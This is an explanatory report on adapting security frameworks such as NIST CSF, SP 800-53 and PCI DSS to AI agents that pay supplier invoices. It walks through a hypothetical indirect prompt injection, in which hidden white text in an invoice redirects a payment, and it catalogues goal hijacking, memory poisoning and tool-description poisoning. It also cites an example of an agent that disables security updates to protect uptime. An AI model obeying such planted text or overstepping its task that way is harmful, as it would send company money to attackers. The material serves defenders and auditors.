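# Securing AI agents that can spend money: adapting cybersecurity frameworks built for human users

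## Why an agent with spending authority needs a different security model

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal someone has given it. Conventional payment software follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent works out its steps from what it has read so far. This lets it handle an invoice in a strange layout or a supplier who quotes the wrong order number, but it also means nobody can list beforehand everything the agent might do. Companies are now experimenting with agents that spend money. The International Monetary Fund's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026) describes a possible shift from payments that a person initiates to payments that an agent decides on. It also points to a tension between payment systems' need for deterministic instructions and the probabilistic behaviour of language models.

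Most payment security was designed for a person at a screen. A password or fingerprint shows who is there, a click shows what that person wants, and somebody can be questioned if something goes wrong. An agent makes identity, intent and accountability harder to establish, even when nobody has stolen a password.

At a hypothetical company, an AI agent pays suppliers. It reads invoices that arrive by email, matches each one to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price), and pays the invoice. It handles 600 invoices a month, worth $1.2 million in total. Over 20 working days, that is an average of 30 invoices and $60,000 a day.

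| Invoices | Number per month | Average | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 540 | $1,200 | $648,000 |
| Larger | 60 | $9,200 | $552,000 |
| All | 600 | $2,000 | $1,200,000 |

The larger invoices make up a tenth of the traffic and 46% of the money.

### How the agent works

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It cannot open a mailbox or move money without tools, which are functions the agent can call to read or change something outside itself. The invoice agent has four tools, which read the inbox, look up purchase orders, edit supplier records and send payments. To call one, the model writes the tool's name and the details, such as the payee and the amount. Ordinary software around the model reads that text and carries out the call.

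The model decides what to do based on its context, which contains the company's standing instructions, any messages from staff, the documents it has opened and the results of earlier tool calls. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works in a loop. The agent receives its instructions, fetches reference material if it needs any, reasons about the next step and writes a tool call. The software executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. Handling a single invoice takes several turns, in which the agent opens the email, finds the purchase order, compares the two and pays. By the last turn, the context contains text from the company, its database and whoever sent the email.

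### From an invoice to a payment

Suppose the company relies on the agent's login and nothing else. An attack could then run like this:

1. The attacker emails an invoice that copies a real supplier's, for an order the company really placed. Under the total, in white letters on a white page, is a sentence announcing that the supplier has changed banks and that the new account must go on file before payment.
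2. The agent calls its inbox tool. The tool returns all the text in the document, and the colour of the letters makes no difference to a model.
3. The context now holds the company's instruction to pay valid invoices, the matching purchase order and the attacker's sentence.
4. The model writes its next tool call. If the attacker's sentence prevails, the call goes to the supplier-record tool and contains the attacker's account number.
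5. The surrounding software executes the call, because the agent has permission to edit supplier records.
6. On the next turn the agent pays. The bank receives a valid credential and a properly formed order, and sends $9,200 to the attacker.

The attacker never logged in to anything. Only step 4 is uncertain, because many such sentences have no effect on models. Every other step is ordinary software working as intended.

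The attacker's sentence is a prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because it arrives in content that the agent reads. Hijacking is a successful prompt injection that makes an agent take an action the attacker wants. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the terms more loosely. In January 2025, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, it defined agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, and it has since used the two terms as synonyms. Keeping the terms separate is useful because a company will see many attempts and wants to know how many end in a payment.

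Attackers already write such invoices. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported an example from the security firm Barracuda in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant to add a fake priority task that changed a vendor's payment details. That assistant only summarised mail, so the attacker still needed an employee to wire the money. At the invented company, the payment no longer needs an employee. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) described this difference in a submission to the US standards institute NIST, saying that a manipulated agent takes a bad action, where a manipulated chatbot would only give a bad answer.

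### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a web page asks for a supplier's name, and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types into a query. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a command can end the name early, and the database will run the rest as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a query with a blank for the name and supplies the name separately. The database determines the command from the query alone, so it treats whatever the visitor types as a name.

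David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and a fix for SQL injection can enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. The line may work because the recruiter's instruction and the CV reach the model in the same form. Developers can train models to favour the real instructions, mark outside text as data or scan for suspicious phrases, but David C sees all of these as attempts to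 impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

That argument is a forecast based on how models work. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some experimental support. Developers normally wrap each piece of the context in tags that mark its source, such as the user or a tool, and train the model to give each source its proper authority. To test whether models keep track of these tags internally, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained small classifiers to recognise from the model's internal state which tag a passage had. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style didn't match its tag. Text that sounded like a user's command registered as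 the user's, even inside a tool's tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least of this confusion and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

So a label on the invoice saying "outside document, do not obey" may influence the model's output, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the invoice. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. Better training may well lower attack success rates, and the survey lists research designs that might one day make the labels enforceable. Reducing how often attacks succeed is still a different kind of protection from a parameterised query, which works for any input.

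An agent that pays invoices is also harder to protect than one that summarises web pages. The summarising agent could, in principle, ignore every instruction it finds on a page. The invoice agent has to act on what its documents contain, because it needs the amount, the due date and the account number to make the payment. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, and they found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress outside content. Those defences are little help to a company whose agent must use that content to make payments.

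### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, the confused deputy. This is a trusted program that someone steers into using its privileges for a person who lacks them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to put their debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

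The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not indicate which one it was using for each job. Hardy could not trace this problem to a faulty line of code. His remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user who wants output in a certain file must then provide access along with the name, which he can do only if he has that access himself.

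The invoice agent is in the compiler's position because the company gives it the authority to pay, while anyone who sends it an invoice supplies the payee's details. Programmers could fix the compiler because its code already treated statistics and debugging output as separate jobs. A language model has no such separation, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The practical advice is to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. For the invented company, this means planning as though anyone who can email an invoice might gain access to the payment screen.

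The damage can also be hard to see. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from allied countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

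### What security built for people takes for granted

Human clerks also fall for false invoices, and companies have tolerated that risk. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a paper from the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why. Desktop systems give people enough access to do serious harm, based on three assumptions: most people act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter many of the others, and everyone acts fairly slowly. When one of these assumptions fails, the loss is usually tolerable. Payment systems depend on two more assumptions, that a credential represents a person and that a click represents what that person wants. Agents weaken all five, though not equally.

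UK and EU rules require "strong customer authentication" for electronic payments, which generally means at least two independent proofs drawn from something the payer knows, has or is. The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that this traditionally assumes a human who enters a PIN, gives a biometric or answers a push notification, none of which an agent can do in the usual sense. Agents authenticate with secret keys or tokens instead. A well-protected key can still establish which agent is making a request, but not who wrote the text the agent is acting on.

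When an agent makes a purchase, the payment order is no longer reliable evidence of what the user intended. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open scheme for payments by agents, is based on the observation that today's payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. An agent's payment order instead comes from a model's interpretation of what the user wants, which can be wrong even when there is no attacker. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person. The user meant only last month's emails from that person, but the agent deletes both sets, and it had permission for every deletion. Donald Kossmann, of the payment-dispute firm Chargebacks911, makes the same point about purchases in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* (2026), where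 he argues that a technically authorised transaction no longer reliably reflects what the customer wanted. His firm sells help with such disputes, but the reasoning does not depend on that.

An agent also removes the delay that gives people time to notice a problem. A clerk takes hours to work through 30 invoices, and in that time a colleague may notice that two suppliers changed banks on the same morning. A hijacked agent could send out a whole month's $1.2 million before anyone opened the day's report, unless something outside the model limited it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in general terms that agents can outpace human monitoring.

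Training is a more mixed case. A company can teach its clerks to phone a supplier on a known number whenever bank details change, and developers can train models to resist injections, which helps. But Ye and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that current defences rely largely on memorised attack patterns, which fail when the wording is new. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses and are more alike than clerks at different firms, so an injection that works against one company's agent may well work against another's.

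The threat of punishment cannot deter an agent, because it has no job or liberty to lose. Only the people and firms around it can be held responsible for a bad payment. The AP2 specification lists four parties that might be responsible (the user who delegated the task, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment network) but does not specify which.

None of this justifies discarding existing security practice. The six agencies say that governance mechanisms designed for humans do not always carry over to agents, but in the same document they advise organisations to secure agents within their established cybersecurity frameworks. These positions are compatible because only some controls depend on human judgement. A cap on a bank account holds whether a clerk or a model sends the payment order, but a control that relies on somebody noticing an odd request, or intending the action they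 clicked, may fail when an agent is acting.

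## Checking which existing controls still work

A gap analysis compares the security controls an organisation already has with the risks of something it wants to add. The company with the invoice agent would sort its controls by whether they still work, need extending or stop working once an agent does the job. It can take the list of controls from published catalogues, which security teams and auditors have used for years.

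NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF) groups the outcomes a security programme should achieve under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each outcome has a code, such as PR.AA-01, which belongs to Protect and concerns managing the identities and credentials of authorised users, services and hardware. NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is more detailed, with specific controls in 20 families, such as AC for access control and AU for audit. NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting selections of these controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. US federal agencies must use SP 800-53, while most private companies can choose whether to.

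PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, has twelve groups of requirements for organisations that handle card data. The invoice agent pays by bank transfer, which PCI DSS doesn't cover. The standard becomes relevant if the agent reads emails containing card numbers, or if the company later lets the agent pay by card. The company should then ask its bank which requirements apply. Even if none apply, the requirements are a useful checklist for a system that moves money.

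### How to run the analysis

The slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) outline how NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI. The steps are to identify a use case, assess its risks, compare those risks with existing controls, and select and tailor controls. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a security programme, an explicit risk tolerance and a process for assessing its controls. In a draft outline for predictive AI (systems that score or forecast), NIST (2026) also assumes that it has implemented the whole moderate baseline. A company whose finance staff share a password has more basic gaps to close before it can use this method.

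The company could run its own analysis in five steps:

1. List everything the agent can read and do. For the invoice agent, the list starts with its four tools.
2. For each existing control, write down the harm it prevents and the exact check that prevents it. "We have a payments policy" is too vague. "The bank refuses any transfer from this account above a set amount" is specific enough.
3. Find out who or what makes that check now that the agent does the clerk's work.
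4. Sort the controls. A control carries over if something outside the model makes the check and the check already covers what the agent does. It needs a new object if the check is sound but leaves out the agent, its tools or its context. It fails if it relies on a person's judgement and that person is no longer there, or on a distinction that a language model doesn't reliably make.
5. Using the agent's own credentials in a test system, have someone attempt whatever the control should prevent.

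The third step can turn up gaps that a review of documents would miss. Suppose the company's policy requires clerks to phone a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. The agent that took over this work can't make phone calls, so the check no longer happens. But the rule is still in the policy, so an auditor who only reads the policy will conclude that the control is in place.

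### Results for the invoice agent

The table covers the agent as it stands, with one login and all four tools. The function code RS and any code that begins with two letters and a full stop come from the CSF. The other letter codes come from SP 800-53.

| Control group | Where to find it | Result | Reason and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and least privilege | PR.AA-05; AC-03, AC-06; PCI DSS 7 | Carries over | Banks and databases enforce permissions outside the model. Remove tools the agent doesn't need. |
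| Separation of duties | PR.AA-05; AC-05 | Carries over | The rule still works, but the company broke it by letting one agent both edit supplier records and pay. |
| Authentication | PR.AA-01, PR.AA-03; IA family; PCI DSS 8 | Needs a new object: the agent | A key identifies the agent but not the author of the text it is acting on. Give the agent its own identity. |
| Audit | PR.PS-04; AU-02, AU-06; PCI DSS 10 | Needs a new object: the context | A hijacked payment looks normal in a payment log. Record what the agent had read as well. |
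| Stored card data | PR.DS; SC-28; PCI DSS 3 | Needs a new object: the context | Card numbers in emails end up in the context and its logs. Mask them first. |
| Supply chain | GV.SC; SR family; PCI DSS 12.8 | Needs new objects: the model and its tools | A new model version or tool can change what the agent does. Review both before use. |
| Incident response | RS; IR family; PCI DSS 12.10 | Needs a new object: the agent | The plan covers intruders and stolen passwords. Add harm done by an agent using its own access. |
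| Input validation | SI-10; PCI DSS 6 | Fails on document text | Filters can't reliably recognise every injection. Validate the tool call as well. |
| Awareness training | PR.AT; AT-02; PCI DSS 12.6 | Fails for the agent | The agent lacks the clerk's habits. Turn the important ones into rules in software. |

**Access and separation of duties.** The least-privilege control in SP 800-53 already covers both users and processes that act on their behalf, as agents do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent keeps using account-management functions under old approvals, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The invoice agent's permissions therefore need checking at every payment.

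Separation of duties normally means that whoever maintains the supplier records cannot also release payments. A company might try to restore this by adding a second agent to approve the first one's work, and the agencies recommend approval by multiple agents for moderate-stakes actions. How much this helps depends on whether the two agents make the same mistakes. If each approver would wrongly pass one fraudulent invoice in 20 and their errors are independent, both will pass only one in 400. But if they are copies of the same model and read the same hidden sentence, they may both pass the same invoices, and the figure could stay close to one in 20.

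Conventional **input validation** checks whether data has the expected form. Every field on the fraudulent invoice from the previous section passes, because the amount is a number, the purchase order exists and the attacker's bank account is real. The hidden sentence isn't in any field, so these checks miss it. Software can search the text for suspicious instructions, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect such controls to only partially mitigate many common risks.

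In its predictive AI outline, NIST suggests that software should detect unauthorised commands (SI-03(08)) by parsing incoming data for system-level commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That may suit a model that reads sensor measurements, but applying it to language-model agents would be risky because it would encourage the false analogy with SQL injection that David C warned against.

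Validation works better later, when the model writes a tool call. The payee, account and amount are then separate fields again, and ordinary software can compare them with the supplier record and the purchase order. The company can also make the incoming text less open-ended. SI-10(05), an optional extension in SP 800-53, restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. This could mean a supplier portal with fixed fields, although an attacker could still write a sentence in the "description" box.

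At its May 2026 working session, NIST showed how it might extend PR.AA-01, the part of its Cybersecurity Framework on managing identities and credentials, to agents. Each agent would have a unique, traceable identity, and organisations would keep secrets such as passwords in an approved vault instead of in code, configuration files or prompts. Prompts are new to that list because a hijacked agent could reveal a password in its context. NIST has a separate project on agent identity.

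The requirements in the audit and card-data rows conflict. An investigator wants a full copy of the agent's context to see which email led to a payment. PCI DSS restricts how organisations store card numbers and generally forbids them to keep a card's security code after the issuer has authorised a payment. If a supplier's email contains a card number and security code, a complete audit log could break the standard. Masking card details before the text reaches the agent largely solves the problem, since this agent doesn't need them.

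**Supply chain.** Companies already vet software suppliers, but agents can acquire new abilities from less familiar sources. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites an analysis of ClawHub, an open marketplace for agent add-ons. The security firm Koi found 824 unauthorised or harmful add-ons among about 10,700, or nearly 8%. The model is also part of the supply chain. NIST warns in its outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. The same caution makes sense for agents, so the company should repeat its tests whenever the provider changes the model.

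Incident plans need a new category for harm caused by an authorised agent, because it can happen without a break-in. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit such cases, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute review of the comments NIST received.

**Awareness training.** Staff who instruct the agent or approve its payments still need training. The agent needs enforced rules rather than reminders. For example, the clerk's phone call can become a rule in the payment software that holds any payment to a recently changed account until an employee records that the supplier has confirmed the change.

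### What official bodies have produced

#### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out on 1 May 2026. According to the law firm Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), it was the first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide the risks into five categories:

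- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, like the procurement agent in the previous section.
- **Design and configuration:** the system around the agent is insecure from the start, for instance because it never rechecks permissions.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. An invoice agent told to avoid late fees might similarly pay invoices that the company is disputing.
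- **Structural:** a fault in one component spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** opaque decisions and fragmented logs make it hard to trace what caused an action.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the invoice agent, which sends $1.2 million a month to outside accounts by transfers that can be hard to reverse. But the agencies also recommend classifying an agent's individual actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so the company could divide the job. Looking up a purchase order and drafting a payment are low-risk, while sending the payment and changing a supplier's bank account are not. The company could start with an agent that only matches invoices and drafts payments, then expand its role as evidence accumulates, which fits the agencies' advice to deploy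 agents in phases.

They also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including simplifying or dropping the process. If most suppliers submitted invoices as structured data, conventional software could match them to purchase orders, and a language model would handle only the exceptions.

#### NIST's work on agents

NIST has done a good deal of preparatory work but has not yet published controls for agents. In January 2026 CAISI, part of NIST, issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026), asking how to measure and improve the security of agents. Comments closed on 9 March. NIST counted over 500 responses, while Wallsten and Oh Lam put the number of substantive comments at over 80. CAISI's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found widespread agreement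 that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting, that agents pose new threats, and that security worries are holding back adoption.

Two sets of guidance are in progress. The broader one, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as the Cyber AI Profile or IR 8596, applies the CSF to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025. Some commenters wanted more about agents, and in May 2026 NIST presented three ways to provide it: a separate section, additions to every CSF outcome, or additions only where agents matter most. It preferred the last. The topics it suggested for discussion included an inventory of tools, policy-based control of high-risk actions and validation of an agent's actions, all of which would help with gaps in the table.

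Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that an official expected the next version in the summer. NIST's project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile* because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and shows no newer draft.

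The second project, a set of control overlays, will be more directly useful to the company. Each overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls tailored to one kind of system. NIST says an overlay can modify controls, set their parameters and add guidance, and that organisations don't have to use it. NIST plans overlays for both single agents and multi-agent systems, but the schedule has slipped. NIST had hoped to issue a public draft of its first overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By May 2026, according to Washington Technology, it was aiming to release the draft overlay for predictive AI in the summer and the one for agents in late summer or early autumn, with final versions by 2027.

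As of 20 October 2026, NIST had not published either agent overlay. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposed use cases, and the only overlay material available to download was the outline for predictive AI. A company deploying an agent now has to tailor the controls itself.

#### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, has published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. Its entries include goal hijacking, tool misuse, and the abuse of identity and privileges. This list of risks can help the company spot missing rows in its table, but it doesn't replace the controls. According to Crowell, the Five Eyes guidance gives the OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as its two references for mapping threats specific to agents.

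OWASP's list also includes "least agency", the principle that an agent should have only as much autonomy as its task requires. This goes beyond least privilege, which limits what an agent can access. The invoice agent, for example, needs access to the payment tool but doesn't need to decide for itself whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine. FDD wants the US government to make least agency a formal procurement standard.

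### Do agents need new frameworks?

Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position among those who commented to NIST was to extend existing frameworks, which Amazon, Microsoft and many others supported. Hardly any commenters wanted to start again, but they disagreed about how much the existing control catalogues leave out.

The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, takes the more conservative position. According to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it considers agents an evolution of AI rather than a new paradigm, and wants NIST to build on what it calls a solid baseline. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, told NIST that current practices in the AI ecosystem frequently violate foundational security principles. If so, many failures could come from neglecting existing controls. Building on those controls is also practical,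 because organisations already know SP 800-53 and auditors have procedures for assessing it. NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software.

NIST's predictive AI outline offers some support for this view. It includes 11 sample controls, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. NIST added explanatory notes to all 11 and set a parameter for one, but didn't change any of the requirements. This is limited evidence about agents, because the outline covers predictive systems and NIST asked reviewers whether it should add entirely new controls.

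FDD argues that the catalogues have serious gaps because federal frameworks assume deterministic software, which only executes predefined instructions. It says NIST's systems engineering guide, SP 800-160, has no mechanism for controlling what an agent may do with an external tool. NIST's guide to secure AI development, SP 800-218A, covers the model but not how organisations deploy and operate an agent. FDD also finds gaps in four SP 800-53 families: access control, authentication, audit and supply chain. It wants MITRE ATLAS to cover "reasoning-layer attacks", in which an attacker manipulates the agent's decisions without compromising its login. Companies can't rely on the model to refuse, either. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two think tanks cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and bypass them more than 90% of the time.

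The attack in the previous section supports the Cybersecurity Coalition's position. It worked because one agent could both change a supplier's bank account and send the payment. Applying AC-05 and AC-06 properly would have removed the agent's tool for editing supplier records. The payment software would then have used the account already on file, and the hidden sentence could not have redirected the $9,200, even if the model had followed it. FDD calls cases like this "authority failures", in which an agent had permission to do something it should never have been able to do, and believes they account for most agent failures. That belief helps the Coalition's case, because least privilege has been in the control catalogues for years.

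A slightly different attack favours FDD. Suppose the company has removed the tool, and a real but dishonest supplier has an order for $3,900. The supplier sends an invoice for $4,800, with a hidden note claiming that the purchasing department has approved a $900 freight surcharge. The agent treats the note as genuine and pays. It uses its own key and a tool it needs, the money goes to the account on file, and the log is complete. The company loses $900 even though least privilege and separation of duties have both worked.

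The weak point is that the company relied on the model to compare the invoice with the order. Ordinary software could have compared the two amounts and stopped the payment. SP 800-53 is broad enough to accommodate such a rule, but a company could follow its access controls carefully without realising that an attacker can influence a comparison made by a language model. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that several commenters, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, want guidance to close this gap and argue for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. NIST could add such guidance to the existing catalogue without writing a new framework.

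Behaviour risks are a harder test of existing controls because they don't require an attacker. None of the nine rows in the table directly addresses an agent that pays a disputed invoice because it has misunderstood its goal. A list of existing controls is a poor way to find such problems, since it starts with the defences a company already has. FDD recommends also working backwards from unacceptable outcomes, using Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory. The company would first decide what those outcomes are, such as a payment to an account that no employee has verified, or a month's money leaving in a day. It would then trace every path to them, whether through an attack, a mistake or a bad configuration, and redesign the system to block those paths. FDD acknowledges that this works best for clearly defined scenarios, and recommends combining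 it with monitoring and human oversight for unforeseen risks.

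## Drawing up the threat model

A threat model sets out what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and how much harm it would do. The company can start with unacceptable outcomes, such as money ending up in a stranger's account, and work backwards through the paths that lead to them. Many of these paths begin with text that someone outside the company wrote.

### What the agent can lose, and to whom

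The company can work through four steps:

1. List what the agent can spend or reveal.
2. List every channel through which text enters its context.
3. For each channel, list everyone who can write to it.
4. For each writer, work out what a successful attack would gain.

The invoice agent can spend whatever is in the payment account. Suppose the company deposits a month's money, $1.2 million, on the first of each month, and nothing outside the model limits what the agent sends. The agent could then send out the full $1.2 million, even if the largest supplier bills only $80,000 a month. The agent can also leak information, which is easier to overlook. It has no tool for sending email, but the payee can read the reference on a bank transfer, and a hijacked agent could put a competitor's prices there.

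| Channel | Who can write to it | What a hostile writer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Whoever administers the agent | Control of every payment |
| Messages from staff | Employees, or anyone who takes over an employee's account | Payments to a chosen account |
| Inbox | Anyone who has the address | Payments to a chosen account, or an inflated payment |
| Purchase orders | Purchasing staff, and suppliers whose product descriptions the staff paste in | Acceptance of a false price or quantity |
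| Supplier records | Finance staff and the agent itself | Every later payment to that supplier |
| Payment results | The bank and the payment software | A second payment, if the result wrongly shows that the first one failed |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains each tool | Influence over every invoice the agent handles |

Wang and colleagues sort an agent's inputs into three levels of trust. Instructions from the developer and the user are trusted, training data and reference databases are partially trusted, and tool results are untrusted. This is a reasonable start, but one label per channel is too coarse for the purchase orders, because the company owns that database but suppliers wrote some of the text in it. Websites also mix text from their owners with text from outsiders. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests browsing agents on copies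 of real sites, chosen because outsiders can edit so much of them, including reviews, comments, posts and bios. It is more useful to label each piece of text by who wrote it than by who owns the system that stores it.

The supplier records need particular care because the agent can write to them. Someone who can influence the agent by email can therefore write indirectly to a channel that the company regards as its own.

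A fault in one part of a system can also cause damage in another. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) listed the layers of agent systems that handle money, including the model's reasoning, its tools, the custody of keys and the settlement of payments. For each ordered pair of layers, they asked whether compromising the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second layer's own defences. For example, a hijacked invoice agent can still pass the bank's checks.

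Mao and colleagues ended up with 12 attack paths, of which they consider four the most immediate risks:

- text that triggers a payment
- a tool that feeds the model false data
- a tool that alters a payment after the model has decided correctly
- a compromised software component that silently changes what the agent does

Several of the other threats, such as manipulated price feeds and collusion over money held in escrow, matter little to a company that pays invoices. The study concentrates on blockchains and payments between programs, and largely excludes traditional bank payments. The company can use the study's method of pairing layers more confidently than its ranking.

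### Which step of the reasoning an attack corrupts

An agent follows a goal, picks a tool, fills in the details and sometimes saves information for later. An attacker can interfere at any of these points. Sorting attacks by the step they corrupt helps with choosing controls, since a check on one step may miss an attack on another. For the invoice agent, the main classes are:

- Replacing the goal. The agent stops processing invoices and starts sending the account's balance to a payee the attacker has named.
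- Switching the tool. The agent is still processing invoices, but where it should look up a purchase order it edits the supplier's record.
- Changing a parameter. The agent calls the payment tool at the right moment, with the attacker's account number or a higher amount.
- Planting false memory. Something in one invoice leads the agent to save a note on the supplier's record, to the effect that this supplier needs no purchase order. Weeks later the agent reads the note as company policy.
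- Poisoning a tool's description. The model relies on a short description of each tool to decide when and how to call it. Someone who alters the description of the purchase-order tool can steer the agent even when every invoice is genuine.
- Passing instructions through another agent. Suppose the company adds a second agent to sort and summarise the mail. An instruction in an email can survive into the summary, which then reaches the invoice agent from a source inside the company.

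Wang and colleagues call parameter changes particularly insidious because the agent still takes the right type of action. For example, a rule that allows the agent to call the payment tool will also allow a payment to the wrong account. In their tests, defences that restricted the choice of tool worked much better against attacks that switched the tool than against attacks that changed the parameters.

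Memory attacks are harder to trace than the others. Mao and colleagues point out that an ordinary injection acts on the current context, while a false memory lasts from one session to the next and may change the agent's behaviour only gradually. By the time a bad payment goes out, the email that caused it may have left the context weeks ago. Mao and colleagues suggest tagging every saved item with its source and time, and restricting which sources can write to memory, which in the invoice agent's case is the supplier records.

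Connections between agents can multiply the damage from an attack. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment in which one compromised agent spread an attack through a network. Its messages contained instructions that made the receiving agents pass those instructions on.

Tools can also cause harm after the model has finished its work. If the payment software is compromised, the model may write a correct order for $2,000 to the right supplier and the software may send a different one. Nothing in the context or the model's reasoning would look wrong. To find the problem, someone would have to compare the order the model wrote with the one the bank received.

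Wang and colleagues also list "delegation exploitation", in which the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a certain document and an attacker adds instructions that go beyond what the user intended. A company is open to this attack if it tells its agent to "follow the payment instructions on the invoice". A sentence announcing a new bank account then looks like part of the agent's job, and it doesn't contradict anything the company wrote. The company can narrow the delegation by naming the fields the agent may take from an invoice, such as the amount and the due date, and leaving out the account number.

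Attackers can also target the human behind the agent. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* describes a classification that lists this person as one of six targets, reachable through misleading summaries or a tiring stream of approval requests.

### Manipulation that contains no instruction

A forged invoice can get an agent to pay without giving it any instructions. The invoice states that a supplier delivered goods and gives an account number, and if nothing available to the agent contradicts it, even a model that reasons flawlessly will pay. The dishonest freight surcharge in the previous section worked similarly, since the hidden note only made a false claim and the agent drew the conclusion itself. If the company later let the agent choose between suppliers, a vendor could try the same thing with glowing product descriptions.

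*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) plants one, three or five false passages among the ten that an agent retrieves to answer a question. The passages are written in the style of a professor, a news agency or a rumour, to test whether an air of authority makes a difference. The researchers measure the share of wrong verdicts among the questions the agent answers, so an agent that declines to answer does not count as misled. The company could score its own agent the same way, since setting an invoice aside for a person to check takes some time but paying a false one loses money.

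Software that scans documents for commands will find none in these cases, but a reliable record to compare the claim with helps. The security firm Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* gives some evidence for this. It describes a test with a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Unlike the cases above, the fake site contained hidden instructions as well as false claims that it was the authoritative address. When the testers also gave the models the genuine site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, one model accepted the fake when it saw the page alongside other sources, and another did so when it saw the page alone.

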